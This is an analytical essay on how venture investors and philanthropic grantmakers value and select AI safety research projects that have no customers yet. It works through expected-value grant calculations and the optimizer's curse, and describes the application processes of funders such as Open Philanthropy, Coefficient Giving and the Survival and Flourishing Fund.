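An early search for customers misses companies whose customers come late, and safety research may have many of these. For example, a company might develop a way to detect deception in AI systems far more capable than today's. Nobody has much reason to buy it until such systems exist, however large the market will be then. An investor who looked for customers before then would find none and stop funding the company.

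### Technologies that venture investors pass over

Venture investors like technologies that they can test cheaply. Software became cheap to test as startups began using free code and renting computers instead of buying them. Kerr and his co-authors cite estimates that an internet company that once cost $5 million to set up could be started a decade later for under $50,000. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes how investors responded by giving a little money to more startups and abandoning more of them. This favoured ideas that reveal their prospects quickly. The share of complex technologies fell, because early tests of them cost more and reveal less.

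Venture investors briefly put a lot of money into renewable energy, for example, including biofuels and solar power, then mostly withdrew. Nobody knows whether a new way of producing energy will be profitable until it works on a large scale, which can require building a whole plant. Investors moved instead to software that helps people use energy more efficiently.

Venture investors fund new drugs, even though these also take a lot of time and money to develop. Kerr and his co-authors explain that a biotechnology company can sell the results of its early experiments. If it shows that a drug once thought to have a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a blockbuster has a 5 per cent chance, a pharmaceutical company may buy it and pay for the rest of the work. Buyers can check the science, and patents stop them from copying it.

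On cost, much safety research looks like software. A few engineers can build a tool for finding bugs or a new test for AI agents, and a customer can try it within weeks. Research on future AI systems is harder to test. A team can try an interpretability method cheaply on a small model, but success there may say little about a much larger one. (Kerr and his co-authors describe how engineers at the nuclear company TerraPower could simulate a reactor on a supercomputer before building one. But the physics of reactors is well understood, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of how large AI models behave.)

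Safety research is also harder to sell than early drug research. Investors in the survey said that about three-quarters of their successful exits were sales to other companies, and an AI developer could buy a safety startup much as a pharmaceutical company buys a biotechnology firm. But only a few companies train the largest models, and they have little reason to buy a startup whose methods they can use for free, except to hire its staff.

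A company that raises money in stages may also run out because investors have lost interest in its field, even if its experiments went well. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, found that in recessions venture investors shift to less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit. A safety company that could raise money without customers in a boom might be unable to do so two years later.

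### Companies that raised money early

Investors' own accounts suggest that needing traction, or evidence that customers want the product, before raising venture capital is at most a rule of thumb. The average firm considers 200 companies a year and invests in four, according to *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019), a summary of a survey of venture investors. When choosing companies, 47 per cent of firms put most weight on the people running the company, and 37 per cent on some aspect of the business, such as its product or market. The published version, *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020), words the result more cautiously than the 2016 draft, calling the team "somewhat more important" than the product or technology.

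In the 2016 draft, 31 per cent of early-stage investors said they did not forecast a company's cash flows, compared with 7 per cent of late-stage investors. Some of the companies that early-stage investors back have no revenue yet, so a forecast would be little better than a guess. Early-stage investors who could compare forecasts with results said that only about a quarter of their companies met projections.

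But 86 per cent of investors considered the likely exit when deciding how much a company was worth, more than considered any other factor. Early-stage investors gave it less weight than late-stage ones and cared more about how large a share of the company they would own. The value of that share still depends on the exit, because a share of a company that nobody will ever buy is worthless unless the company pays dividends.

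These are investors' descriptions of their own behaviour from 2015 and 2016, and most people the researchers contacted did not reply. How investors have treated safety companies is better evidence. Three formal verification companies raised their first large sums in 2026.

Pramaana Labs, based in San Francisco, raised $27 million in June in a seed round led by Khosla Ventures. Its software translates rules such as the US tax code into a formal language and returns an answer only if it can prove that the answer follows from those rules. The announcement by Pramaana Labs (2026) describes the founders' work at Google and other companies and names a former head of the US tax authority as an adviser, but mentions no customers. Business Standard reported that the company would spend the money on training its models and hiring researchers and subject-matter experts, which suggests that much of the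 product was still to be built.

SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) lists tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance as the company's first markets. People already pay accountants, doctors and lawyers a great deal to avoid mistakes in these fields. If software could do even a small part of that checking, the company might become very large, which could be enough to satisfy an investor.

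&Truth, a public benefit corporation started in early 2026, raised much more. In October it announced a $70 million seed round to build tools that check software and produce proofs other people can inspect. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, mentions no customer either, and notes that the company published no benchmark results for its claim that it can make verification thousands of times faster. The company did not disclose its valuation, but if its investors bought 20 per cent and had the same expectations as the fund in the invented case, they would need an exit of $42 billion at a 5 per cent chance of success, or $8.75 billion at 24 per cent.

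&Truth's investors may have thought they could already see a market. AI systems have become good at finding flaws in software, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, so companies have more reason to want software without them. The founders, who include a Stanford professor, Clark Barrett, may also have impressed the investors. Or some investors may have been willing to accept a lower return, since the company said its backers came from both AI safety and venture capital, though it did not name them. &Truth plans to release its basic libraries for free, so its investors must expect it to make money from something else.

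Either company may have had customers it didn't mention, because some customers want secrecy. But a startup with well-known customers usually has strong reason to mention them.

Sequent, the London startup, raised only $2.2 million in what it called a pre-seed round. It is the only one of the three with a named customer. Dina reports that Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, was already paying for Sequent's proofs when the startup announced the round, but not whether Curve had signed up before the investors did.

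Curve is also an unusual customer. Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads the programming language Vyper, and in 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into the program that translates Vyper code for computers to run. Two years later, attackers used it to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. Curve therefore knew what a missing proof could cost, and knew the people offering one. Its contract shows that the product is good enough for somebody to buy, but is weaker evidence that a bank that has never had such a loss would buy it.

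The smallest of these three rounds went to the only company with a known paying customer. Three companies are too few to show that customers don't matter, and all three raised money during a boom in AI investment. But the Pramaana Labs and &Truth rounds make it unlikely that investors insist on revenue before investing.

Venture investors need the prospect of a large return before their fund ends. Current revenue is one sign of that prospect, and a strong team or an obviously expensive problem can be another. Tallinn and other investors who care about safety may accept a smaller return, but if they buy shares hoping to get their money back, they still need an exit.

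Venture investors need a prospect of revenue as well as users. If every large developer adopted a free safety test, the group behind it would in one sense have excellent traction, but a share in the group would be worth nothing to a fund unless the group could one day charge for the test or something related.

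## How a grantmaker values work that earns nothing

A free safety test that every developer used could be exactly what a donor had hoped for. The case for paying for such work before it has buyers rests on four premises:

1. The donor wants a result in the world and no repayment.
2. A small chance of a large result can justify the cost.
3. The work must be ready before demand for it appears.
4. Nobody else will fund it in time.

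If all four are true, a donor can reasonably fund a project that will earn nothing and will probably fail, but any of the four can be false.

A donor who needs the money back is an investor and has to think about exits, as did the fund that needed its interpretability company to reach $1.8 billion. A donor who mainly wants recognition will prefer projects that look good immediately.

A grantmaker who rejects long shots should fund work with proven effects, even if its best possible result is modest. There are good reasons to reject long shots. Some people think it is wrong to gamble with money that could certainly help somebody. Others accept a 10 per cent chance of success but not one in a billion, because if they accepted odds that small, a large enough imaginary benefit could justify anything. Accepting a 10 per cent chance is enough to make the case for most safety grants.

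The donor can wait and let customers pay if the work does not have to be ready early. A company that wants a proof about its payment software can order one when it needs it. But a way to detect deception in very capable AI systems might take five years to develop, and developers might need it within months of building such a system.

A grant's counterfactual impact is how much it changes what would have happened without it. If somebody else would have paid for the work, the grant achieves little. A grant for a tool that a developer would have built in the same year anyway has almost no counterfactual impact, however useful the tool is.

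### Hits-based giving

The best-known defence of philanthropic grants that will probably fail is *Hits-based Giving* (2016), by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another $1 million grant that has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. He considers them equally good because both prevent 500 deaths on average. He was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, as long as success would do enough good.

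Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, paid for research on farming in poor countries. Many people think this research set off the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that may have saved more than a billion people from starvation. In another of his examples, Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

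Famous successes are a biased sample, since few people write books about donors whose projects failed. Karnofsky acknowledged this but argued that he had not drawn his examples from a huge pool, because few donors were so prominent in their fields even before these gifts. He did not count the failures. Later that year, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, suggested a study of how often hits-based giving succeeds and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out.

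In a talk the following year, Karnofsky (2017) described a donor who makes ten big bets, of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and one succeeds well enough to make up for them. He pointed out that many venture capitalists reason the same way.

Unlike a venture fund's return, a donor's return includes the benefit to everyone who uses a free tool. If another funder pays for a promising project, a venture fund loses the deal, but a donor gets the result without spending anything. A donor can also wait decades for a result, which few venture funds can do.

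A donor is worse off than a venture fund in two ways. A fund can eventually judge its choices by its financial returns, but a donor may never learn whether a grant worked, because nobody can observe an accident that a tool prevented. A grant can also do harm that outweighs the money spent, for example by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner, while a fund can lose only what it invested. Karnofsky therefore recommended considering the worst plausible outcome of a grant as well as the best.

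Karnofsky also gave up some rules that protect donors from mistakes. A hits-based donor does not insist on strong evidence or expert consensus, because an idea that has both has probably attracted other funders already. He expected such a donor to look overconfident and badly informed, and admitted that the donor might be both. His answer was to study each field deeply, look for the best arguments against a grant, and worry if no expert agreed. This helps, but a donor who expects nine failures in ten can still make bad grants for years without noticing.

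### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky used three criteria to decide where to look for hits. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do. Neglectedness is how little others spend on it. Tractability is how much progress extra money would bring.

The three factors can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth $10 billion, and each 1 per cent increase in spending on it solves another 0.01 per cent of the problem, worth $1 million. If the world spends $20 million a year on the problem, a $3 million grant raises spending by 15 per cent and does $15 million of good. If the world already spends $300 million, the same grant raises spending by 1 per cent and does $1 million of good.

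Coefficient Giving still works this way. Fellows on its technical team may write assessments of possible projects under the three headings and interview outside experts for them, according to MATS's description of the training placement, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. By contrast, donors tend to pick causes that are familiar or that have touched them personally, such as cancer research after a relative's diagnosis, as Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) observes.

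Neglectedness is the most disputed of the three. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that other funders may have stayed away because they know something the grantmaker doesn't. In *tlevin's quick takes*, on the same forum, tlevin calls neglectedness a rough guide to tractability, because cheap solutions may still be available if few people have worked on a problem. But large sums can go to a problem and achieve little, so he thinks it is often easier to ask directly what more money would do.

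Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024. But AI safety research is becoming less neglected. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In the simple calculation above, a sixfold increase in total spending would cut the value of a $3 million grant to a sixth.

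Coefficient Giving would reply that the field's scores on the other two criteria have risen at the same time. It believes that very powerful AI may arrive sooner than it used to think, and that better AI models have given safety researchers more to work with. That may be right, but a donor in 2026 still can't rely on the field's old reputation for being neglected and has to check each project separately.

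### Valuing a $3 million grant

In the last section's invented case, a company wanted $3 million to develop an interpretability tool. Now imagine that a nonprofit team wants the same sum to develop a tool that it would give away. The funder estimates that:

- developers have a 10 per cent chance of adopting the tool;
- if they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing equivalent would have happened without the grant;
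- certain adoption would be worth $150 million to the funder;
- there is a 2 per cent chance that the project does $50 million of harm, perhaps because a developer trusts the tool too much and releases a dangerous model.

The value of the grant is then:

- Expected benefit: 0.10 × 0.50 × $150 million = $7.5 million
- Expected harm: 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million
- Value: $7.5 million − $1 million = $6.5 million

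This is more than twice the cost, so the funder should make the grant. If the chance of adoption were only 3 per cent, the grant would be worth $1.25 million and the funder should refuse. The grant's value equals its cost when the chance of adoption is about 5.3 per cent.

The $150 million is the most the funder would pay if adoption were certain, given what else it could do with the money. It is not a revenue forecast, and the funder should lower the figure if it finds better projects elsewhere. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, framed the same problem as where to set the bar for recommending a grant.

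The three criteria are all in the calculation. The $150 million measures importance, the 10 per cent measures tractability, and the 50 per cent depends largely on neglectedness. The funder has to be fairly wrong about one of them before the decision changes:

| Change to one estimate | Value of the grant | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5 million | Yes |
| Chance of adoption is 3%, not 10% | $1.25 million | No |
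| Chance that it would not have happened anyway is 20%, not 50% | $2 million | No |
| Adoption is worth $75 million, not $150 million | $2.75 million | No |
| Chance of harm is 10%, not 2% | $2.5 million | No |

Even good grants of this kind usually make no difference. Each has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an adoption that would not otherwise have happened. If a funder makes ten such grants and their outcomes are independent, the chance that none leads to such an adoption is 60 per cent. With fifty grants, which would cost $150 million, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. So a small funder can't learn much about its own judgement from a few failed grants.

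### When every number is a guess

Nobody can measure the chance that developers will adopt a tool that does not exist yet. If the funder's first three estimates are all double the true values, the grant's value is slightly negative, and if they are all half the true values, it is $59 million. A range this wide may make the calculation seem pointless.

But the funder has to decide, and a refusal also depends on guesses. A funder who accepts the other figures and turns the team down must think the chance of adoption is below 5.3 per cent. Writing the numbers down lets a colleague dispute that estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate any better founded. A funder should be suspicious of an answer that would change if the figures changed slightly.

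The funder can also pay to find out more before committing, as a venture fund does when it invests in stages. Suppose it thinks the chance of adoption is equally likely to be 17 per cent or 3 per cent, which averages 10 per cent. At 17 per cent, the grant is worth $11.75 million. At 3 per cent, it is worth $1.25 million, which is $1.75 million less than it costs. If a short trial on a large model revealed the true figure, the funder would avoid that loss half the time, so the trial would be worth up to $875,000. Few real trials would be so conclusive, and they also take time.

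### Why the best-looking proposals disappoint

When a funder compares many proposals, the one with the highest estimate probably has real merit, but the funder is also likely to have overestimated it, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than they estimated.

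In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets nothing. The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, not the 0.22 given in the original paper.

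More options make the curse worse. Suppose a funder is comparing 30 proposals that each cost $3 million and are really worth $2 million, and its estimates are typically wrong by $2 million in either direction. The highest of 30 such errors averages about two standard deviations, or $4 million, so the best-looking proposal will appear to be worth around $6 million, twice its cost, when it is really worth a third less than its cost.

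Smith and Winkler recommended correcting for this with Bayesian methods, which combine an estimate with what one would have expected before making it. For example, similar projects might be worth $2 million on average, with true values that typically differ from this by $2 million. If the funder's estimates are also typically wrong by $2 million, it should use the value halfway between the average and its estimate. The interpretability grant would then be worth $4.25 million instead of $6.5 million, and the funder should still pay. If its estimates are typically wrong by $4 million, it should move only a fifth of the way from the average to its estimate. That would value the grant at $2.9 million, and the funder should refuse it.

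This correction is hard for a hits-based donor to apply, because it assumes that values cluster around an average and the donor is looking for the rare project worth a hundred times more than the rest. A cautious correction could sharply lower a high estimate that was right. To make the correction, the donor also needs to know how past projects turned out, and AI safety funders have few finished projects to go by. Some scepticism about the highest estimates is still better than none, because a funder that makes no correction will pay for too many projects that only looked good.

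### Would a developer have paid anyway?

The 50 per cent in the calculation is hard to defend. Developers already pay for some safety work, and OpenAI had stronger reasons to do so after the Hugging Face break-in. A donor who pays for the same work may only be saving the developers money. The developers might spend that money on other safety research, in which case the grant still does some good, or on making AI more powerful.

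Most research on whether funding replaces private research spending or adds to it concerns government money. David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of studies on public research spending and found mixed results. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, is much more confident that public money adds to private spending. It cites an OECD finding that each dollar governments give to companies leads to $1.70 of research on average, which implies that the companies add 70 cents of their own.

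A donor who chooses badly can do poorly even if the average benefit per dollar spent is above one dollar. The Cato Institute's *The R&D Boondoggle*, a critique of American research subsidies, warns that a programme can appear successful by paying for projects that needed no subsidy. Good projects are easier to fund from other sources, so a grantmaker who looks only for likely successes will tend to pick projects that could have been funded elsewhere.

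In the invented case, a second team might offer a tool with a 40 per cent chance of adoption, four times the first team's. But if there is a 95 per cent chance that a developer would build it anyway, the expected benefit is 0.40 × 0.05 × $150 million = $3 million. Subtracting $1 million of expected harm leaves $2 million, which is less than the grant costs, so the first team is still the better choice even though it is more likely to fail.

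A donor's grant can also replace money that another donor would have given. Karnofsky advised donors to get to know the other funders in a field and to hesitate before funding something that suits one of them. Either that funder would have paid for it a little later, or it has already refused for a good reason.

Still, a donor who always assumes that somebody else will pay may leave good work unfunded. Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that AISTOF, a much smaller fund, had been supporting such research in the meantime. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, reports that many critical gaps also remain because the funder has had no good applications to fill them. More money from another donor would help fill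 these gaps only if it persuaded somebody to start a team.

### Giving now or later

A donor can also invest the money and make grants later, when the world's needs are clearer. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) makes a strong case for leaving much of the research until later. Early researchers may work on the wrong problem, because distant problems are hard to foresee, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

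But he thought other work was more valuable if done early. Training people and attracting new researchers has benefits for years, and so does noticing early that a field is heading in the wrong direction. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, so extra money later can't make up for lost time. He added that a field needs some early research to attract people at all.

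When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Coefficient Giving now thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. If Coefficient Giving is right, much of the time Ord wanted researchers to wait has passed.

Economic models disagree about how fast funders should spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Unspent money earns interest, while money spent on research or influence makes the world better prepared. The paper concludes that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and about 35 per cent if safety is hard and human-level AI is likely to arrive around 2030. It estimates actual spending at 3 per cent at most.

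In a competing model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never rises above 5 per cent a year, even if AI timelines are short. Its author warns that the model is wrong. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best schedule does 39 per cent better than spending a steady 4 per cent a year in one scenario, and less than 2 per cent better in another. The results depend so much on the assumptions that a donor can't use either model to decide how fast to spend.

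The dispute sharpened in 2026 because AI shares had risen so much. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the researchers William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for saving most philanthropic money until AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that donors could use AI systems as researchers instead of hiring scarce human ones.

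Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors own the same shares. Someone who gives $1 billion now might supply half of a year's philanthropic funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold and other donors are then giving $1 trillion a year, the same person's $10 billion will be about 1 per cent of the total. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might spend 5 per cent of the budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund suggests 30 to 50 per cent. Manifund would benefit from faster giving, but its point about other donors is good.

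It also matters for the $3 million team, which has a 5 per cent chance of making the difference. If the funder waited until its $3 million had grown to $30 million, it could pay for ten similar teams. But if by then there were a 95 per cent chance that someone else would do each team's work anyway, the ten teams together would lead to no more additional adoptions than the one team would today. Waiting would be better if the work were still neglected, the funder could find ten good teams, and their tools still arrived in time.

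The case for giving early is strongest for new organisations, because researchers need time to learn a field and evaluators need time to earn the trust of governments and developers. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by a field-builder, predicts that the largest new donors will begin by expanding existing organisations. A small donor who helps start an organisation now could therefore influence where much larger sums go later. MacAskill and Davidson partly agree. MacAskill thinks the best grants now may be those that help donors give well later, and worries that money and AI labour may not be able to speed up learning that donors must get from experience.

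A donor has more reason to wait before funding work that a team could finish quickly once the need was clear. If AI systems will soon be able to write a library of proofs in a week, a donor gains little by paying people to spend three years on it now, unless somebody needs it sooner.

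## How grantmakers choose projects without sales figures

A funder that decides to give now still has to choose between teams that have no customers. It can read their proposals, question the teams and ask people who know the field. Funders differ in how many people must approve a grant and how long approval takes.

### A proposal's path through an open call

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for about $40 million, to be spent over five months on technical AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred its favourites, such as tests of whether AI systems could secretly sabotage their developers, and put a dagger beside areas where it would be harder to persuade, such as new kinds of language model that are easier to understand. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its grantmakers knew.

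A university team with a method for making a language model forget how to build dangerous viruses, for example, would apply under "robust unlearning", which Open Philanthropy had marked with neither a star nor a dagger. The team would first send a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant, partly because it wanted to learn how much demand there was for its money.

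If the idea looked promising, Open Philanthropy asked for a full proposal, preferably within six weeks, with a research plan, a timeline and a budget. It limited overheads, which universities charge for things like buildings and administration, to 10 per cent of a project's direct costs. A team with $400,000 of direct costs could ask for at most $440,000.

The proposal also had to meet technical criteria for its area. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, required researchers working on unlearning to test their method against an attacker with full access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The attacker would start without the deleted information and try to recover it from the model. The test is demanding, and the guide cites three papers in which existing methods failed to remove the information. A model that had only learned to refuse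 questions about viruses would fail the test.

Criteria like these partly substitute for a customer's judgment, because they define what counts as a working product. But the funder wrote them, so a method could meet every criterion and still be too slow or expensive for any developer to use.

A written proposal and a short video call would usually be enough to decide on a small grant. Larger grants, up to about $5 million, needed more discussion, and new organisations faced a higher bar than existing ones. In its original announcement, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of the application, but it later counted the two months from the full proposal.

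Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* reports that in 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 50 days for American universities and 22 days for other American nonprofits. If the unlearning team took six weeks to write its proposal and everything else went to plan, it would receive the money about five and a half months after sending its first 300 words.

The call helped the funder's technical safety team more than triple its giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The team made more than 200 grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving had changed its approval process for this call so that the team could move faster.

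### Coefficient Giving's practice in 2026

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself rather than through open calls. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If the colleagues are interested, the investigator usually spends one to three months on the case, or four to six for a complex or multi-year grant. A typical investigation takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time.

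The investigator then makes the case to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within one or two weeks. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants they approve are paid, so an approved team can be fairly confident of receiving the money. Certain senior staff also have a small budget they can spend without the standard approval process.

The technical safety team also tries to create projects that nobody has proposed. MATS explains in its fellowship description that junior grantmakers may pitch neglected work to potential grantees and help plan new organisations, as well as process incoming proposals. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving writes in his letter that starting a new grantee takes far more staff time per dollar at first but can achieve more later. He also warns against treating grantees almost as subcontractors for the funder's own plan.

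Applicants also depend on the funder's priorities staying the same. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was closing its forecasting fund while it still had proposals to review. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting, it told applicants to expect fewer grants than originally announced.

### Valuing each further dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a group of outsiders, called recommenders, to help distribute Tallinn's money. It uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which the fund says Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka.

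Recommenders estimate how much good a project's first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then gives each recommender a turn to direct some money and uses these estimates to decide where it goes.

For example, a recommender might have $300,000 to divide between two projects in steps of $100,000. She values each step as follows:

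| Project | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 5 |

The first $100,000 goes to A, where it is worth 10. The remaining $200,000 goes to B, where the first $100,000 is worth 7 and the second is worth 5, because another $100,000 for A would be worth only 4. The total value is 22. If the recommender had just ranked the projects and given A everything it could use, the total would have been 21.

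A second recommender can change this result. If he gives his $100,000 to A before the first recommender allocates her money, she gives $200,000 to B and her last $100,000 to A, so each project gets $200,000. This stops a popular project from collecting more than it can use, but it could also tempt a recommender to understate how much she likes A in the hope that someone else will fund it.

Tallinn decides how much to rely on each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve recommenders took part in 2025: six on a main track, three on a track about using AI to protect freedom and three on a track about fairness. The fund had expected each smaller track to recommend $2 million to $4 million. The freedom track ended up with $14 million and the fairness track with $1.8 million, which suggests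 that Tallinn trusted the freedom recommenders' choices much more.

One group's enthusiasm can be enough for a large grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received recommendations worth $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the freedom track. FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, had broader support, because $676,000 of its $919,000 came from a simulated recommender that the fund created by averaging everybody's estimates.

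Whether one recommender's enthusiasm should be enough to fund a project depends on why the recommenders disagree. If she knows something the others don't, averaging the scores will hide it. A project she values at 9 and two colleagues value at 0 averages 3, and loses to one that all three value at 4. But if everyone is guessing, the most enthusiastic recommender is probably the one who overestimated the most, which is also why the best-looking proposals tend to disappoint.

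The procedure is also slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a round takes six to eight months. To be sure of a place in the 2026 round, an applicant first needed a "speculation grant", which a trusted individual can approve early. The money usually arrives within a month of approval, but a team that none of these individuals backs will rarely reach the recommenders.

In 2025, about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Of the $548,000 due to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, $428,000 depended on outside donations.

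Lightcone Commons uses the same process and wants it to take less time. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 23 August 2026 as the deadline for Lightcone Commons' first round and 23 October, two months later, as the date for recommendations.

### Regranting and government calls

At Manifund, a donor can give a budget to a regrantor, who knows the field and chooses the projects alone. Because no committee is involved, a grant can take only days. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often rough estimates, counts 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of about $26,000.

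Regranting suits a researcher who needs computing time next week and would otherwise have to stop work. But a regrantor deciding alone may miss an obvious flaw that a colleague would have noticed, or be too generous to friends. Manifund publishes its grants, so outsiders can at least criticise them.

The Alignment Project is closer to a conventional research programme. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that grew out of the 2023 taskforce, created it to fund independent alignment research. Business Today reports that projects will typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and may also get computing power and expert advice. The research subjects include economics, cryptography and cognitive science as well as computer science.

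In February 2026, OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, bringing the total to more than £27 million (about $34 million). The company supplied roughly a fifth of the money for research that could show that its own methods are unsafe. It said its funding would not influence the existing selection process and would only allow more of the approved projects to go ahead.

There is some reason to believe this, because the institute runs the selection and a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant. But the assurance comes from OpenAI, and a donor can influence a programme without asking for anything. Officials who hope for a second contribution might hesitate over a project that could embarrass the company. To remove that temptation, a donor could promise several years of funding in advance.

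### What grantmakers check

Most funders use similar criteria but word them differently. The clearest list is in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, which ran alongside its technical call.

Grantmakers want to know how the research would reduce harm, which they call its theory of change. The unlearning team might argue that a developer would apply its method before releasing a model, so that a terrorist could not use the model to build a virus. But the method might damage the model's knowledge of ordinary medicine, the developer might not use it, or the terrorist might use a different model. A grantmaker can ask developers whether they would use the method. They can say yes without committing to anything, so their answer is weak evidence, like the free pilots that a venture investor has good reason to discount.

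Grantmakers also consider the team's record. Open Philanthropy's governance staff look for past success with similar projects and for good judgement under uncertainty. They would consider a researcher with no record if the project were promising and well defined, and they suggest that experienced advisers could help. Elsewhere, Open Philanthropy says that many of its favourite grants go, without conditions, to a person who is "fantastic at doing something the field needs". Funding a person in this way makes sense when the research will probably change direction, but it favours people who have already had a chance to prove themselves.

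A funder needs people who understand the work to judge its technical merit. According to its 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies, reviews proposals itself, then sends strong ones to technical advisers. One useful test is whether an experiment could show that the researchers are wrong. If the unlearning team planned to test its method only by asking the model ordinary questions about viruses, a good adviser would object.

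A sound project may not need a grant. The Foresight Institute accepts applications from companies but expects them to explain why they need one. Coefficient Giving's investigators ask how a grantee would use grants of different sizes, which helps show whether the last $100,000 would achieve as much as the first. Grantmakers need to check the answers because applicants have an incentive to say the project would fail without the full amount.

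Grantmakers also consider how a project could do harm. Open Philanthropy wanted governance applicants to identify the most serious risks instead of listing every conceivable one. In technical research, grantmakers particularly worry about speeding up dangerous capabilities. For example, a method that keeps AI agents on task for a week might prevent accidents but also make the agents useful enough for developers to release them sooner. A grantmaker has to estimate which effect is larger and whether developers would soon have found the method anyway. Researchers could keep their results private, but then fewer people could use or check them.

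Funders disagree about how much this risk matters. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, while Schmidt Sciences funds safety research alongside work to accelerate AI capabilities. One of them could therefore welcome a proposal that worries the other.

A funder has to decide what would count as progress. The Foresight Institute favours projects that can show concrete results within one to three years. Open Philanthropy usually preferred to give a new governance grantee $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider a larger grant if the work went well. Coefficient Giving doesn't normally require formal written reports, but its investigators often check on a project every six months.

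A good milestone helps the funder judge whether the work is succeeding. "Publish two papers" is easy to check but is weak evidence of success. A more informative milestone is "An outside team spends 100 hours trying to recover the deleted information and fails." If the team recovers the information, the project has missed its milestone, but the funder has learned that the method doesn't work and can stop paying for it.

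A venture investor asks about many of the same subjects but looks for different answers:

| Subject | Grantmaker | Venture investor |
|---|---|---|
| Route to use | Will somebody use the result, and will that reduce harm? | Will enough customers pay for it? |
| Team | Have they done good research, and do they have good judgement? | Can they build a product, hire staff and sell? |
| Technical merit | Would the method survive a serious attempt to break it? | Does it work well enough to sell, and can rivals copy it? |
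| Need for money | Would the work happen without this grant? | Will this round last until the company can raise the next one? |
| Possible harm | Could it speed up dangerous capabilities or give false confidence? | Could it lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers? |
| Progress | Has the team learned or built what it said it would? | Have users, contracts and revenue grown? |
| Next decision | Renew, expand or stop | Invest again, refuse or look for an exit |

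Grantmakers and venture funds differ most in how they weigh a project's need for money. A grantmaker has reason to spend its money elsewhere if other donors want to support a project, whereas a venture fund may take other investors' interest in a company as a good sign and try harder to invest.

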